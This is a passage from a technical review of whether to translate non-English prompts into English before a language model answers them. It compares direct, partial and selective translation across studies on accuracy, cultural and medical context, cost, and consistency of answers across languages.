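Liu and colleagues looked for the same effect in M3Exam, a collection of real school exam questions from several countries. They chose the language and social science questions because these were likely to require local knowledge. For example, one question about a Swahili proverb is harder to answer correctly after translation. Translation lowered the scores of both Qwen and Yi on the Chinese questions, though it could help in other languages, especially for Yi.

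The researchers blame the Chinese losses on "translationese", the unnatural wording that translation tends to produce. They also converted the output of each layer of two smaller models into words as the models processed Chinese prompts, then identified the language of those words. The words were mostly Chinese for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and mostly from various other languages for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The researchers suggest that staying in Chinese avoids losing information, but they did not test whether this difference between the models affects their answers.

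In a broader test, using real users' requests from the ShareGPT site, ChatGPT's replies to the original requests beat its replies to translated ones in Japanese, Chinese and Spanish. The need for local cultural knowledge may explain less of this result than it appears to. GPT-4o judged that between 30% (Ukrainian) and 74% (Romanian) of the requests required such knowledge, but the standard was generous. One Chinese request that qualified asked the model to turn a short argument, about someone checking email instead of helping to move things, into a dramatic scene.

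How well a model handles the language explains Liu and colleagues' results better than the cultural content of the requests does. If cultural knowledge were the reason to answer in the original language, the advantage of doing so should be larger for requests that need that knowledge. When Liu and colleagues looked at only those requests, the pattern of results hardly changed for ChatGPT or Llama, and ChatGPT often did better with translation in low-resource languages.

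#### Choosing the best language for each topic

In *Language Specific Knowledge*, Agarwal, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025) asked whether a model has a best language for each topic, which need not be English or the user's own. They tested nine small models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) in 16 languages, using questions from three multiple-choice tests: CultureAtlas (customs around the world), BLEnD (everyday life in different countries) and Social IQa (common sense about social situations).

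They grouped the training questions by topic and had each model answer them in every language, reasoning in that language as well. For each topic, they recorded the language with the highest accuracy. The model then answered new questions in the best language for the closest topic. Formally, for a group of questions $C_j$ and a set of languages $\mathcal{L}$, the chosen language is

$$\ell^*(C_j)=\arg\max_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}}\ \text{Acc}_\ell(C_j),$$

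where $\text{Acc}_\ell(C_j)$ is the model's average accuracy on those questions in language $\ell$.

On CultureAtlas, this method beat the best competing approach by a relative 10.4%, which would raise a score of 50% to about 55%. It beat English alone by an average of 23.6% on BLEnD and 11.9% on Social IQa. On these two tests, however, it did no better than using the single best language for every question. English was the best language for most topics in both tests, so the improvement over English must come from the minority of cases where another language did better.

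At least one of those cases looks more like a failure in English than knowledge the model can reach only in another language. On BLEnD, gemma-3-12b-it scored 24% in English, about the same as guessing among four options, and 51% when it chose the language for each question. A model of that size should do better than chance in English on questions about everyday life.

The chosen languages also fit poorly with the idea that a model answers questions about a culture best in that culture's own language. For questions about Chinese customs, the best language was Chinese for some models but Italian, Portuguese or Russian for others. In a small demonstration, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the expected answer to which sport American women watch most, tennis, only in Hindi and Japanese. With 16 languages to choose from, some will score highest by luck, although Agarwal and colleagues checked their choices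 on separate test questions.

The study is only indirect evidence for direct prompting. All three tests were in English, and GPT-4o-mini translated the questions into the other 15 languages, so every non-English question was a translation. The results show that English is not always the best language for a small model, but not that the user's own language is better.

### Questions whose answer depends on place

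Both arguments so far assume that a question has one right answer. Some questions, such as how much to tip in a restaurant, don't, and for these, agreement between languages may be a fault. Medicine is a difficult case because doctors everywhere draw on the same research, yet medical practice varies between countries. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) review the two opposing views and ask professionals which they hold.

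On one view, medical correctness does not depend on language, because a drug acts on the body in the same way whether the patient asks about it in Hindi or English. Most multilingual medical benchmarks are built on this assumption. Two of them, MedExpQA and CasiMedicos, translate questions from a Spanish medical licensing exam and treat the Spanish doctors' answers as correct in every language.

Some differences between a model's answers in different languages are hard to defend. Xu and Hu (2026), cited by Bui and colleagues, found that GPT-4o and Qwen3 rated depression as less severe and gave more stigmatizing answers when prompted in Chinese than in English. The severity of a patient's depression does not depend on the language used to describe it. Pre-translation would remove such differences if the translations were faithful.

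On the other view, some variation is meaningful because the right advice depends on the health system and the patient's circumstances. For example, American and German-speaking doctors both want to identify patients at high risk of fractures, but their osteoporosis guidelines use different methods. The American guideline combines bone density with FRAX, a risk calculator that uses about ten variables. The guideline for German-speaking countries uses a tool that takes in bone density, gender, age and about 50 other variables. Bui and colleagues call these differences subtle and attribute them to scientific evidence, social and economic conditions, and preferences. A patient in Munich who asks how her doctor will assess her risk needs an answer based on the guideline for German-speaking countries. If she has not mentioned Germany and a system translates her question into English, the model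 loses its only clue to where she lives.

A single standard can also impose one country's norms on people elsewhere. When Dey and colleagues (2025) evaluated a chatbot that gives Indian women information about sexual and reproductive health, HealthBench, a widely used medical benchmark, marked some suitable answers as wrong. It penalized dietary advice that did not match a list of fish sold in the United States and breastfeeding advice that left out American federal law.

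The two views can be reconciled because they fit different questions. For example, answers about how a drug works should not vary, but answers about the age at which screening starts may. But Bui and colleagues found no benchmark that separates the two kinds of question, and no study of whether patients are better off with uniform or adapted answers.

#### What professionals prefer

Bui and colleagues surveyed 170 medical professionals, 121 people working in language technology and 57 anthropologists in Germany, Spain and the United States. They asked respondents to choose whether an answer should rest only on current scientific knowledge, regardless of the language of the question, or follow the medical practices of the culture to which that language belongs.

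Averaged over the three countries, 54% of medical professionals and 61% of language technologists chose the first statement, compared with 19% of anthropologists. Among medical professionals, the share was 65% in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States. Of the six national groups of medical professionals and technologists, only the German medical professionals differed significantly from an even split.

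The choice offered to respondents left out a reasonable middle position, that advice should follow the guidelines of the country where the patient lives, whatever language the patient uses. Some respondents made similar points. Of 44 relevant comments, 13 said that the medical content should stay the same while the way of communicating it could change, and eight said that language and culture are different things. The survey also drew partly on paid online participants, and it used an easy check for language technologists, who had to complete the title of a famous paper. The results show that opinion is divided, but they are not evidence that either approach serves patients better.

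#### Stating the country instead

The main reply to this third argument is that users can say where they live. Language is a poor guide to place. As Bui and colleagues point out, a question in Spanish might come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, who face different clinical norms and resources. Direct prompting gives the model the same clue in all three cases. That clue could mislead the model when, for example, a Turkish speaker in Berlin asks about German screening rules. Saying "I live in Buenos Aires" is more precise, and translation into English preserves this information.

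Many users will not think to mention their country. Bui and colleagues note that such context is often missing and that language then becomes the default clue. Language is a better clue in some cases than in others, because most people who write in Japanese live in Japan, whereas Spanish is an official language in some 20 countries. A service that translates prompts could make up for losing this clue by telling the model which language the user wrote in, or by asking where the user lives when the answer depends on it.

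A model may still give the wrong advice even when it knows the patient's country. Bui and colleagues cite a study by Zeng and colleagues (2025) in which ChatGPT did not reliably give the right advice on bowel cancer screening for different countries. They suggest training models on questions from each region and letting them look up national guidelines. A system that knew the patient was in Germany could look up the German osteoporosis guideline just as well after translating the question as before.

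## The case for translating only some prompts or parts of prompts

Developers can translate only the parts of a prompt that a model handles better in English (partial translation), or only the prompts that it would otherwise misread (selective translation). With either approach, they hope to get most of the accuracy that full translation offers while avoiding translation errors where translating would help little. Researchers use these names inconsistently. *Beyond English* calls partial translation "selective pre-translation", and *No One Fits All* (2026) uses "selective-translate prompting" for an English instruction followed by an untranslated question.

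### Splitting a prompt into parts

In *Beyond English*, Itai Mondshine and colleagues divide a prompt into four parts. The instruction describes the task, the context is the material the model works on, the examples are solved cases, and the output is the model's reply. Each part can be in English or in the original language, which gives 16 combinations with examples and eight without.

The researchers compared these combinations in 35 languages, with about 11 languages per task and 250 questions per language, using Google Translate for the translations. Two of the four tasks require the model to copy from a text: a phrase that answers a question, or the names of people, places and organizations. The other two are summarizing news articles and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows which combinations went with the highest scores for GPT-3.5, the main model. "Either"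 means the language made no difference.

| Task | Languages | Instruction | Context | Examples | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from a passage | High-resource | Either | Original | Original | Original |
| Answering from a passage | Low-resource | Either | Original | Original | Original |
| Finding names | High-resource | Either | Original | Original | Original |
| Finding names | Low-resource | Either | Original | Original | English |
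| News summaries | High-resource | Original | Original | Either | Either |
| News summaries | Low-resource | English | English | Original | English |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | High-resource | Either | Original | English | Same as instruction |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Low-resource | Either | English | Original | Same as instruction |

Leaving the text untranslated worked better on both copying tasks, including with Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral. The scoring probably explains part of the difference, because a correct answer may no longer match the reference wording after translation into English and back. In Russian, the best combination scored 0.69 out of 1 for overlap with the reference answers, while the published percentages imply about 0.65 for direct prompting and 0.17 for full translation. The 0.17 almost certainly understates how well GPT-3.5 understood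 the translated Russian passages.

The other tasks gave less stable results. The best combination for summaries varied between models with no clear pattern. BLOOMZ, a model trained for multilingual use, did best when the whole prompt was in one language, which was the original language for the copying tasks and English for the other two. Full translation beat direct prompting on summaries for GPT-3.5 in all ten languages, but Liu and colleagues found that it lowered ChatGPT's scores on the same test.

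The main result of *Beyond English* is that the best combination beat direct prompting in 90% of languages and full translation in 92%. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers picked the best combination for each language after seeing the scores. If all 24 combinations were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, one other than direct prompting would still score highest 96% of the time.

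The sizes of the gains are more informative. In Swahili, the model judged 73% of sentence pairs correctly with the best combination, compared with roughly 46% with direct prompting and 57% with full translation. That task involves no copying, so the scoring problem doesn't arise, but choosing the best combination after seeing the scores inflates this gain too. A developer would have to choose one beforehand.

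Partial translation also reduces the harm done by a poor translator. When the researchers translated whole prompts for the passage task, languages with better translations tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.23. With the best partial translation, the correlation fell to 0.05, as would be expected if the passage, the longest part of the prompt, is left untranslated.

### The language of the instructions

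The simplest form of partial translation is to write the instructions once in English and leave the user's message untranslated. *A Fair Comparison without Translationese* (Enomoto, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared this with writing the instructions in the user's language. Earlier comparisons had often translated the English instructions, which put the other languages at a disadvantage. Enomoto and colleagues instead had GPT-4 draft the instructions separately in each language from one list of contents, and native speakers then polished them. The test questions also came from texts that were not translated from English.

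The table averages three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters over five to seven high-resource languages.

| Task | English instructions | Instructions in the user's language | Machine-translated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a word with a simpler one | 40.0 | 42.5 | 36.7 |
| Answering from a passage | 32.4 | 24.6 | 23.1 |
| Rating reviews "good" or "bad" (English labels) | 89.1 | 82.9 | 83.9 |
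| Rating reviews (labels in the user's language) | 72.9 | 75.0 | 70.7 |

English instructions worked better for answering questions from a passage, partly because instructions in the user's language more often led models to respond that the passage contained no answer. For the reviews, writing the instructions in the same language as the labels helped. The last column shows how easily translation can damage an instruction. The Japanese translation of "a simpler synonym" dropped the "a", so models often listed several synonyms when the test required one.

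Changing the language of the instructions also changed many answers. On the passage task, the two versions produced identical text in only 30% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. Some of the differences come from random sampling, since the models ran at a temperature of 0.6, and some answers may have differed only in wording.

Gupta, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *How and Where to Translate?*, found that translating the same part of a prompt can raise one model's accuracy and lower another's. They studied a digital assistant that matches each request to one of a list of descriptions. For example, a French speaker's request for a reminder to go shopping at five o'clock should match "User wants to set a reminder or alarm for a future event." The request always stayed in French or Hindi. The researchers started with the rest of the prompt in English and translated parts of it into the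 user's language, the reverse of pre-translation. The table shows the relative change in accuracy from that starting point.

| Model | Hindi: instructions | Hindi: instructions and descriptions | French: instructions | French: instructions and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −7.3% | −10.9% | −24.5% | −32.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | −16.7% | −33.3% | −2.3% | −9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +6.7% | −2.2% | +5.7% | −13.4% |
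| BLOOMZ-7b1 | −3.2% | −7.1% | +7.0% | +13.4% |
| BLOOMZ-7b1-mt | +1.0% | −1.3% | +4.3% | +9.7% |

Llama and Mistral-Nemo did better with English, while Qwen gained from instructions in the user's language as long as the descriptions stayed in English. Every model lost accuracy in Hindi when the descriptions were also in Hindi. An answer counted as correct only if the model copied the right description word for word, so some of these losses may reflect trouble writing Hindi rather than understanding the request. The starting accuracies were low, between 19% and 45%.

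A third study suggests that, averaged over many prompts, the language of the instructions matters little. In *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. They built 1,000 of them by randomly combining short components such as "You are a mathematician", then tested them on three small open models in five languages, covering academic subjects, mathematics and moral judgment.

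Using English system prompts for all five languages did not bring the answers closer together. The share of questions that got the same answer in every language was 26.53% with English system prompts and 26.76% with system prompts in the language of the question. Accuracy averaged 50.33% with English system prompts and 50.97% with same-language ones. Accuracy and answer length both varied slightly more between languages with English system prompts, and these differences were statistically significant.

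The wording of the system prompt mattered far more than its language. When Zhang and colleagues used an automatic search to improve the English prompts, average accuracy rose by 4 to 10 points, depending on the model, and agreement across the five languages rose by 5 to 9. The baseline was weak, though, because it consisted of random prompts, some of which told the model to answer in an odd style. The improved prompts were still in English, but they led the models to reason mostly in the language of the question. For Spanish questions, the share of reasoning steps in Spanish rose from 50% to 95%. Among the prompt components, instructions to mix or switch languages did the most harm to accuracy and consistency, often because switching distorted the meaning.

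### Telling which prompts need translation

Selective translation depends on recognizing the prompts that a model would misread. In an example from Kang and Kim, the signs are visible in the model's working. A Swahili word problem says that a family's daughters have adopted 7 kittens, and that their mother calls to say one house cat has had three times that number and another has had 12. The correct total is 40. The working from gpt-oss-20b included several readings of the Swahili and a note that one phrase was ambiguous. The model then tripled 12 instead of 7 and answered 55, with no mention of the ambiguity in its final reply.

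Asking a model whether it understood a question is a poor way to decide when to translate. Qwen3-4B solved 9% of the easy problems in Yoruba without this check. It solved 5% when it had to report after each answer whether it had understood the question, and got a translation and a second attempt if it reported that it had not.

*Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* proposes translating only the questions that a model appears to have misunderstood. The model first works through the original question. A small classifier then uses the model's internal state at the end of that work to predict whether it misunderstood. If so, the model starts again with an English translation at the beginning of its working. In the paper's preliminary tests, this did better than replacing the question with the translation and asking for a reply in the user's language. However,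 the model has to answer some questions twice, and the classifier can mistake difficulty for misunderstanding. In Kang and Kim's tests on the hardest mathematics problems, it flagged for translation 63.5% of questions that were already in English.

### Training a model to ask for a translation

Kang and Kim trained the answering model itself to decide whether to translate. Their method, LUAR (Language Understanding Boundary-aware Reinforcement Learning), lets the model call an external translator partway through its reasoning and continue from the English version, while the original question remains available.

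Training requires a measure of when translation helps. For each question $q$, the untrained model produces four answers from the original text and four with the correct English version added. If $d(q)$ and $t(q)$ are the shares of correct answers without and with the English, the usefulness label is

$$u(q)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } t(q)\ge d(q)+0.5,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With four answers of each kind, translation counts as useful for a problem only if the English version produces at least two more correct answers. A Swahili problem qualifies if the model solves it once in four tries directly and three times with the English, but not if it goes from two to three. Because four tries is a small sample, some problems will qualify by chance. If a model had a 50% chance of solving a problem with or without the English, luck alone would mark translation as useful about 14% of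 the time.

The first training stage teaches the model to use the translator at all. The model is trained on its own correct answers to mathematics problems that GPT-4.1 had translated into Arabic, Thai and Swahili. For each problem, the training example comes from whichever approach succeeded more often, using the translator or answering directly, with ties going to direct answering. This rule is looser than the usefulness label, so the examples include plenty of translator calls.

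In the second stage, the model answers each new problem eight times, decides for itself each time whether to call the translator, and receives these rewards:

| Answer | Called the translator | Translation useful, $u(q)=1$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Yes | 1.1 |
| Correct | No | Yes or no | 1.0 |
| Correct | Yes | No | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Yes or no | Yes or no | 0 |

Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. It divides each answer's distance from the group average by the spread of rewards in that group, so a difference of 0.1 can have a large effect when the spread is small. If all eight answers are correct and four of them called the translator needlessly, the rewards differ only because of those calls. If some answers are wrong, correctness affects training more than needless calls do.

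Kang and Kim's full method, which based the reward on whether calling the translator was useful, reached an average accuracy of 54.4%. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model called the translator more and more often, and accuracy was 53.1%. When they subtracted 0.1 for every call, useful or not, the model made fewer calls and accuracy fell to 50.3%.

#### Accuracy and cost

The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over ten languages and four sets of questions: easy, medium and hard mathematics, and a mix of mathematics, science and engineering. GPT-4.1 did the translation. The costs come from a separate run and are relative to direct prompting.

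| Method | Average accuracy | Prompts translated | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No translation | 44.93% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Model reports whether it understood | 46.96% | 15.0% | – |
| Translator offered as an optional tool | 48.68% | 9.9% | – |
| Detector | 52.68% | 35.5% | 1.57 |
| LUAR | 54.39% | 20.3% | 0.93 |
| Every prompt translated | 55.39% | 100% | 2.02 |

LUAR scored within a point of full translation while translating a fifth of the prompts. But the comparison favors LUAR, because its model had extra training on mathematics and the model that received full translation did not. On the hard problems, LUAR's accuracy in English rose from 23.2% to 30.9%, which cannot be due to translation. It also beat full translation on the medium and hard problems overall. On the easy problems, LUAR achieved about three-quarters of the gain from full translation (82.9%, against 64.4% without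 translation and 88.6% with full translation), but on the mixed set it achieved only about half.

LUAR's advantage over the detector did not hold for the larger Qwen3-8B. The published scores for the four sets average 54.3% for LUAR, 55.2% for the detector and 56.2% for full translation.

LUAR cost less than direct prompting mainly because the trained model wrote shorter answers, averaging 6,623 tokens (pieces of text) instead of 9,251. Kang and Kim estimate that with answers of equal length, LUAR would have cost 1.21 times as much as direct prompting, still well below full translation. Full translation was expensive partly because of the choice of models. Kang and Kim priced GPT-4.1 at $2 per million tokens read and $8 per million written, against $0.20 for Qwen3-4B, so translating a question cost nearly as much as answering it. With a cheaper translator or a more expensive answering model,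 full translation would add proportionally less to the cost. Full translation added almost no delay, taking 11.97 seconds per question compared with 11.77 without translation.

#### Which languages gained

The next table shows accuracy on the easy mathematics problems. The last column covers all four sets and shows how often LUAR called the translator for questions that the untrained model solved only with translation.

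| Language | No translation | Every prompt translated | LUAR | Calls where translation was needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 8.53% | 78.40% | 56.27% | 61.3% |
| Zulu | 8.00% | 88.53% | 87.20% | 94.3% |
| Swahili | 32.53% | 84.80% | 89.60% | 98.0% |
| Telugu | 66.67% | 81.87% | 68.00% | 7.7% |
| Bengali | 82.93% | 91.20% | 81.60% | 0% |
| Thai | 83.73% | 90.40% | 85.07% | 0% |
| Chinese | 86.93% | 92.80% | 89.07% | 0% |
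| Arabic | 89.33% | 91.20% | 89.60% | 0% |
| Korean | 89.60% | 90.93% | 86.67% | 0% |
| English | 95.73% | 95.73% | 95.73% | – |

LUAR learned to call the translator for Yoruba and Zulu, although neither was among its training languages. It mostly failed to call it for Telugu, where full translation added 15 points, and Bengali, where full translation added 8. The decision seems to depend mostly on the language. In Swahili, the model called the translator even for 80% of the questions it could reliably solve without help. It did distinguish somewhat between questions in the same language, most clearly in Yoruba, where it called the translator for 61% of the questions that needed translation and 23% of those that did not. A rule that translated every prompt in Yoruba, Zulu, Swahili and Telugu would probably provide much of the benefit, but a developer would first have to test each language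 to decide which ones to include.

The Yoruba and Zulu gains on these problems are probably larger than in practice, because GPT-4.1 produced the questions from English and then translated them back. On the mixed set, where people had reviewed the Yoruba version, full translation raised accuracy from 42.3% to 64.3%, while LUAR reached only 46.7%. Those questions are multiple-choice and cover other subjects, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

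### Selective translation and agreement

Kang and Kim measured accuracy, not whether answers agree across languages, but their scores limit how much the answers could have agreed. Without translation, Qwen3-4B solved 95.7% of the easy problems in English and 8.5% in Yoruba, so its answers could match on at most 13% of them. With LUAR it solved 95.7% and 56.3%, so at least 52% must have matched. When a model does very badly in a language, translating prompts from that language into English almost has to bring its answers closer to the ones it gives in English.

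The effect on consistency between two languages other than English is less certain. Without translation, the model solved about 8% of the easy problems in each of Yoruba and Zulu. If it had made the same mistakes in both, its answers would have matched almost every time. With LUAR, accuracy was 56% in Yoruba and 87% in Zulu, so the answers could match on at most 69% of the problems. Agreement very probably rose here too, because wrong answers to mathematics problems rarely coincide, but a method can in principle improve accuracy in both languages while reducing consistency between them.

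Full translation gives the model nearly the same English text whatever the original language. Selective translation gives it that shared text only for the languages, or the individual questions, that go through the translator. A question might reach the model in English from a Zulu speaker and in Telugu from a Telugu speaker, and any difference between the model's knowledge in English and in Telugu would then make its answers disagree. Letting the model choose a language other than English would add more ways for this to happen.

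Translating only some prompts is riskiest for questions without a single right answer, because it can make answers that matched across languages diverge. For example, without translation, a model might tell both Japanese and Korean speakers not to tip in restaurants. If a router sends only the Korean question for translation into English, the model may answer based on American customs and recommend a 20% tip.

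## Whether translation makes factual answers agree

Translating every version of a question into English should make factual answers agree more often, but few studies have measured whether it does. The most informative is by Diskind and colleagues, who tested several ways of having a model answer in a language other than the user's. They report the accuracy of every method, including translation into English, but they report how often answers matched across languages only for some of the other methods.

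### Accuracy when the model answers through English

The study uses two sets of questions. The first, CLIKE, draws on Wikidata, a public database, and covers facts that Wikipedia documents in all the languages tested. The researchers used about 2,000 of its subjects, which gave about 18,000 questions in 13 languages. The second, introduced in *ECLeKTic* (2025), covers 12 languages and asks about subjects that have a Wikipedia article in only one of them. For example, a model may have to answer a question in Korean using a fact it learned from a Hebrew article.

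The six models date from 2024 and 2025: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 3 235B and Grok 4.1 Fast. In the English route, the model translates the prompt into English, answers it and translates the answer back, all in one response. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each answer was correct, whatever its wording or language. The researchers checked 100 examples by hand and found no errors in its judgments.

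| Language of the question | CLIKE, direct | CLIKE, through English | ECLeKTic, direct | ECLeKTic, through English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.5% | 66.5% | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| French | 64.4% | 70.5% | 41.4% | 48.7% |
| Italian | 63.8% | 68.1% | 42.7% | 50.8% |
| Spanish | 66.5% | 70.0% | 39.6% | 50.0% |
| Portuguese | – | – | 41.1% | 48.2% |
| German | – | – | 47.4% | 51.8% |
| Indonesian | – | – | 40.6% | 49.0% |
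| Russian | 50.2% | 63.8% | – | – |
| Ukrainian | 53.6% | 71.1% | – | – |
| Bulgarian | 68.2% | 79.2% | – | – |
| Hindi | 65.1% | 70.4% | 29.7% | 46.4% |
| Bengali | 44.4% | 61.2% | – | – |
| Chinese | 37.3% | 54.3% | 36.7% | 49.5% |
| Japanese | 39.3% | 67.2% | 35.4% | 42.7% |
| Korean | – | – | 29.9% | 42.4% |
| Hebrew | 49.4% | 67.9% | 32.0% | 47.7% |
| Arabic | 43.3% | 58.8% | – | – |
| Average | 54.8% | 66.8% | 38.4% | 47.6% |

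Accuracy rose in every language except English, where there was nothing to translate. The size of the gain seems to depend on script. On CLIKE, the average gain was about 5 points in French, Italian and Spanish and 16 points in the nine languages that use non-Latin scripts. On ECLeKTic, the gains were 8 and 13 points. A model that reads a foreign name in Japanese or Hebrew letters has to connect it with the same name in Latin letters, and translating the question makes the model form that connection before it answers.

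The CLIKE figures are better for comparing methods than for comparing languages. Judging by the published margins of error, the test had nearly 2,000 questions in English but only about 190 in Hindi, so the set of questions was not the same in every language. The margins also suggest that the averages are for one of the six models. On ECLeKTic, though, the researchers found that answering through other languages helped all six.

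Some of the gain does not depend on English. When the model reasoned in the user's own language before answering, it achieved more than half of the English route's accuracy gain on CLIKE and about two-thirds of it on ECLeKTic. Its average accuracy reached 61.3% on CLIKE and 44.6% on ECLeKTic. On CLIKE, this approach came within a point of the English route in French, Italian and Chinese, but was about 15 points behind in Japanese and Bengali.

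Repeated attempts also helped. The researchers had the model answer each ECLeKTic question 13 times in the user's own language, then used a selection step that could pick an answer even if only a few attempts had produced it. This reached 50.6%, more than a single pass through English, but took far more computation. On CLIKE, 13 attempts in the user's language reached 64.1% at best, which was below the result from going through English.

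### Letting the model choose the language

Letting the model choose the language worked better than translating into English. In this method, the prompt stated that the fact might not be recorded in English, then instructed the model to consider where it probably originated, choose a suitable language, and reason and answer in that language. Accuracy on ECLeKTic rose to 53.1%, compared with 47.6% when translating into English. The method also raised accuracy on questions asked in English, from 44.5% to 56.2%.

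When the model worked through English, it gave the wrong university for the Argentine jurist Stiglitz. When it could choose which language to use, it picked Spanish because of his name and answered correctly. Another question, asked in Portuguese, was what goes into Gloriao, a traditional drink, besides burnt sugar, boiled water and spirits. The model answered lemon zest when it worked through English, but correctly answered coffee when it stayed in Portuguese.

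The advantage over English comes partly from the prompt, which also told the model to reason step by step. With a shorter prompt that let it choose a language but left out this instruction, the model scored about 50%. It scored 51.0% when told which language the fact came from, slightly less than when asked to work that out itself.

Asking for answers in two languages within one response did not help. Diskind and colleagues had the model answer in a language of its choice and also in English. In 99% of cases its answer stayed the same after the first change of language. A model apparently tends to repeat an answer it has already written, so comparing answers within one response is a poor way to detect mistakes.

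### Separating agreement from accuracy

Diskind and colleagues test whether a method raises agreement by more than its higher accuracy would explain. They sort each pair of answers into three groups: both right, one right or both wrong. They then calculate how often answers would agree if the new method changed only the sizes of the groups.

Let $P_0(\text{agree}\mid s)$ be the share of pairs in group $s$ that agree under the old method, and $P_1(s)$ the share of all pairs that fall into that group under the new one. The expected consistency is

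$$C_{\text{expected}}=\sum_{s}P_0(\text{agree}\mid s)\,P_1(s),$$

and the accuracy-adjusted consistency gain is the observed consistency minus this figure.

In an invented example, two answers always agree when both are right, never agree when only one is right, and agree 30% of the time when both are wrong.

| | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 40% | 30% | 30% | 49% |
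| New method, expected | 60% | 20% | 20% | 66% |
| New method, observed | 60% | 20% | 20% | 70% |

Higher accuracy alone should raise agreement from 40 + 0 + 9 = 49% with the old method to 60 + 0 + 6 = 66% with the new one. If the researchers observe 70%, the adjusted gain is the remaining 4 points.

Those 4 points must come from the last group, where both answers are wrong, because two right answers always agree and a right answer never matches a wrong one. In the example, the share of pairs of wrong answers that match rises from 30% to 50%. The same reasoning applies to almost any question with a single right answer, apart from errors by the judge. The accuracy-adjusted consistency gain therefore mostly measures how much more often a model makes the same mistake in both languages.

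Diskind and colleagues regard consistency as valuable in its own right because it makes a model's behavior predictable. That view is reasonable for a company that wants to give all its customers the same answer. But a positive adjusted gain does not mean users are better informed.

The adjustment also assumes that wrong answers would keep matching at the old rate. A better method tends to solve the easier questions first, and wrong answers to the harder questions that remain might match more or less often. Some of a measured gain could reflect this change in which questions are answered wrongly.

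*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) takes the claims that a model judges correctly in English and measures the share that it also judges correctly in the other language. This measure does not count shared mistakes as agreement, but it still rises with accuracy in the second language, so it does not separate agreement from accuracy.

### How much agreement rose

With direct prompting, answers in two languages agreed 49.8% of the time. The table shows how much higher the agreement rate was with three other methods.

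| Method | Observed agreement | Expected from accuracy | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in the user's language | 58.5% | 56.8% | 1.7 |
| Language chosen by the model | 70.8% | 66.4% | 4.3 |
| Answers from many languages combined | 74.1% | 68.1% | 6.0 |

In the second method, the model chose a language using the shorter prompt, without being told to reason about the fact's origin. In the third, it answered each question through every language in the test, and a selection step combined the results.

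Accuracy explains most of the improvement, accounting for 16.6 of the 21 points gained when the model chose the language and 18.3 of the 24.3 points gained by combining many languages. All three adjusted gains were statistically significant (p < 0.001). But one question can contribute up to 78 language pairs, which are not independent, so the tests probably underestimate the uncertainty.

The study does not directly measure whether pre-translation makes answers agree, because the table has no row for translation into English alone, but the accuracy figures allow a rough estimate. On CLIKE, the English route (66.8%) was more accurate than reasoning in the user's language (61.3%) but less accurate than letting the model choose (70.4%). Its agreement should therefore lie between 56.8% and 66.4%, probably at about 62%.

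The observed figure for English could well be higher. Both of the methods with the largest gains can send different versions of a question through the same languages. Japanese and Bulgarian questions about the same Spanish town may both lead the model to choose Spanish, and the combined method puts every question through the same set of languages. Translating into English does this more completely, since every question goes through one language. If this causes the extra agreement, English should produce some too, including on wrong answers.

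Repetition may also contribute to the combined method's 6-point gain in agreement, because the method uses about 13 answers per question while direct prompting uses one. In tests by Piratla and colleagues, combining several answers improved the transfer of knowledge between languages by up to 12 points. The agreement table doesn't include 13 attempts in the user's own language, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from repetition. Using different languages did improve accuracy. On CLIKE, the most common answer was correct about 72% of the time when the attempts went through different languages, compared with 61% when they all stayed in the user's own.

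The effect of translation may also depend on which facts are tested. The agreement figures cover facts that Wikipedia documents in every language. *ECLeKTic* points out that a model may have memorized well-known facts separately in many languages, which makes consistent answers easy. Facts documented in only one language should be a harder test, and translation could have a larger or smaller effect on them.

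### Translating only the name

*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest direct test, though it changes only one part of the question. It tested 12 small models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, on 2,619 facts in 17 languages. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an answer, such as France, capital and Paris.

The researchers suspected that models often fail to recognize that two names in different languages refer to the same thing. They first had each model translate the subjects and answers between languages, with three sample translations in each prompt. Across the 136 language pairs, models answered more consistently where they translated the subjects well, with a correlation above 0.7. Models sometimes translated names well but still answered inconsistently, and they rarely answered consistently when they translated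 names poorly. Knowing the names therefore seems necessary for consistency, but not sufficient.

They then put the English name of the subject into prompts in the other languages, so a Japanese question about the capital of France would contain the English word "France". The paper reports that this substantially improved both accuracy and consistency, especially in models trained mostly on English. This supports the idea that unfamiliar names cause many of the disagreements, and it fits the larger gains that Diskind and colleagues found in languages with other scripts.

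The result does not yet show that pre-translation makes answers agree, because the rest of the question stayed in the original language. The paper also uses the same consistency measure as *MultiLoKo*, which counts only correct answers and so depends heavily on accuracy. If a model's errors in two languages are unrelated, raising its accuracy in both from 50% to 70% raises this score from 33% to 54%. Without an adjustment for accuracy, the improvement in consistency could come from the improvement in accuracy.

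*Found in Translation* (2025) has a model answer in several languages, then translates the answers into English to compare them, so it does not test pre-translation either. The method is useful for longer answers, which can agree on some facts and leave out others. It checks whether the English answer supports the translated one and whether the translated one covers the same information, since a vague answer could pass the first check by saying very little.

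### The same reasoning under different prompts

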